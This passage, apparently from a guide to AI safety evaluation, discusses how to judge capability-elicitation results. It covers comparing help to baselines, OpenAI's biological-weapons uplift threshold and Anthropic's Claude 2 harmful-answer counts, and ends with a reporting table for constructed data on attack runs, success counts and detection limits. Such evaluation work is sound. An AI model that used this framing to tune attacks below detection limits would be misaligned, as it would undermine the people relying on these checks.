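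The objection is much stronger when the help could have done the job without the model. In Kaur's terms, a procedure that reports success with 90% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones provides no evidence. Evaluators can address this by giving the same help to a weaker model, or to people without a model. Suppose a team needs 200 expert hours to complete a task with an old model and 10 with a new one. Both models' curves eventually rise, but the new model has saved the team 190 hours. If the team needs 200 hours with either model, the evaluator has learned little about the new one.

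OpenAI's policy threshold for biological and chemical weapons includes a comparison like this. A model reaches the High level if it gives beginners meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to tools available in 2021. A curve without that baseline could show that beginners succeed with the model, but not how much the model contributed.

### What a report should state

Readers can check a safety decision only if the evaluator reports enough about the runs. Kaur cites the documentation for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four out of 328 prompts had produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, but Anthropic did not report how many answers were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer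 to what users experience.

A report on the constructed data would need at least these entries.

| Item | Entry for the constructed data |
|---|---|
| Effort range | 0.3M to 100M tokens per run |
| Runs and successes | 20 runs at each of six budgets, with 0, 0, 1, 8, 15 and 16 successes |
| Reasons for stopping | Unknown for all 80 failed runs |
| Slope at the cap | Nearly 4 points per tenfold increase in tokens, from the fitted curve |
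| Detection limit | 13.9% per run at each budget |
| Attackers considered | One with 1M tokens per run, and one with 100M in total |
| Test on a model known to have the ability | None |

The missing reasons for stopping matter most for the first attacker, because they could show whether runs at 1M tokens were close to success. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends also giving the transcripts to independent reviewers. They could fill in the missing reasons and check the 40 successes.

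With the run counts, a reader can also repeat the calculation for an attacker the developer didn't consider.
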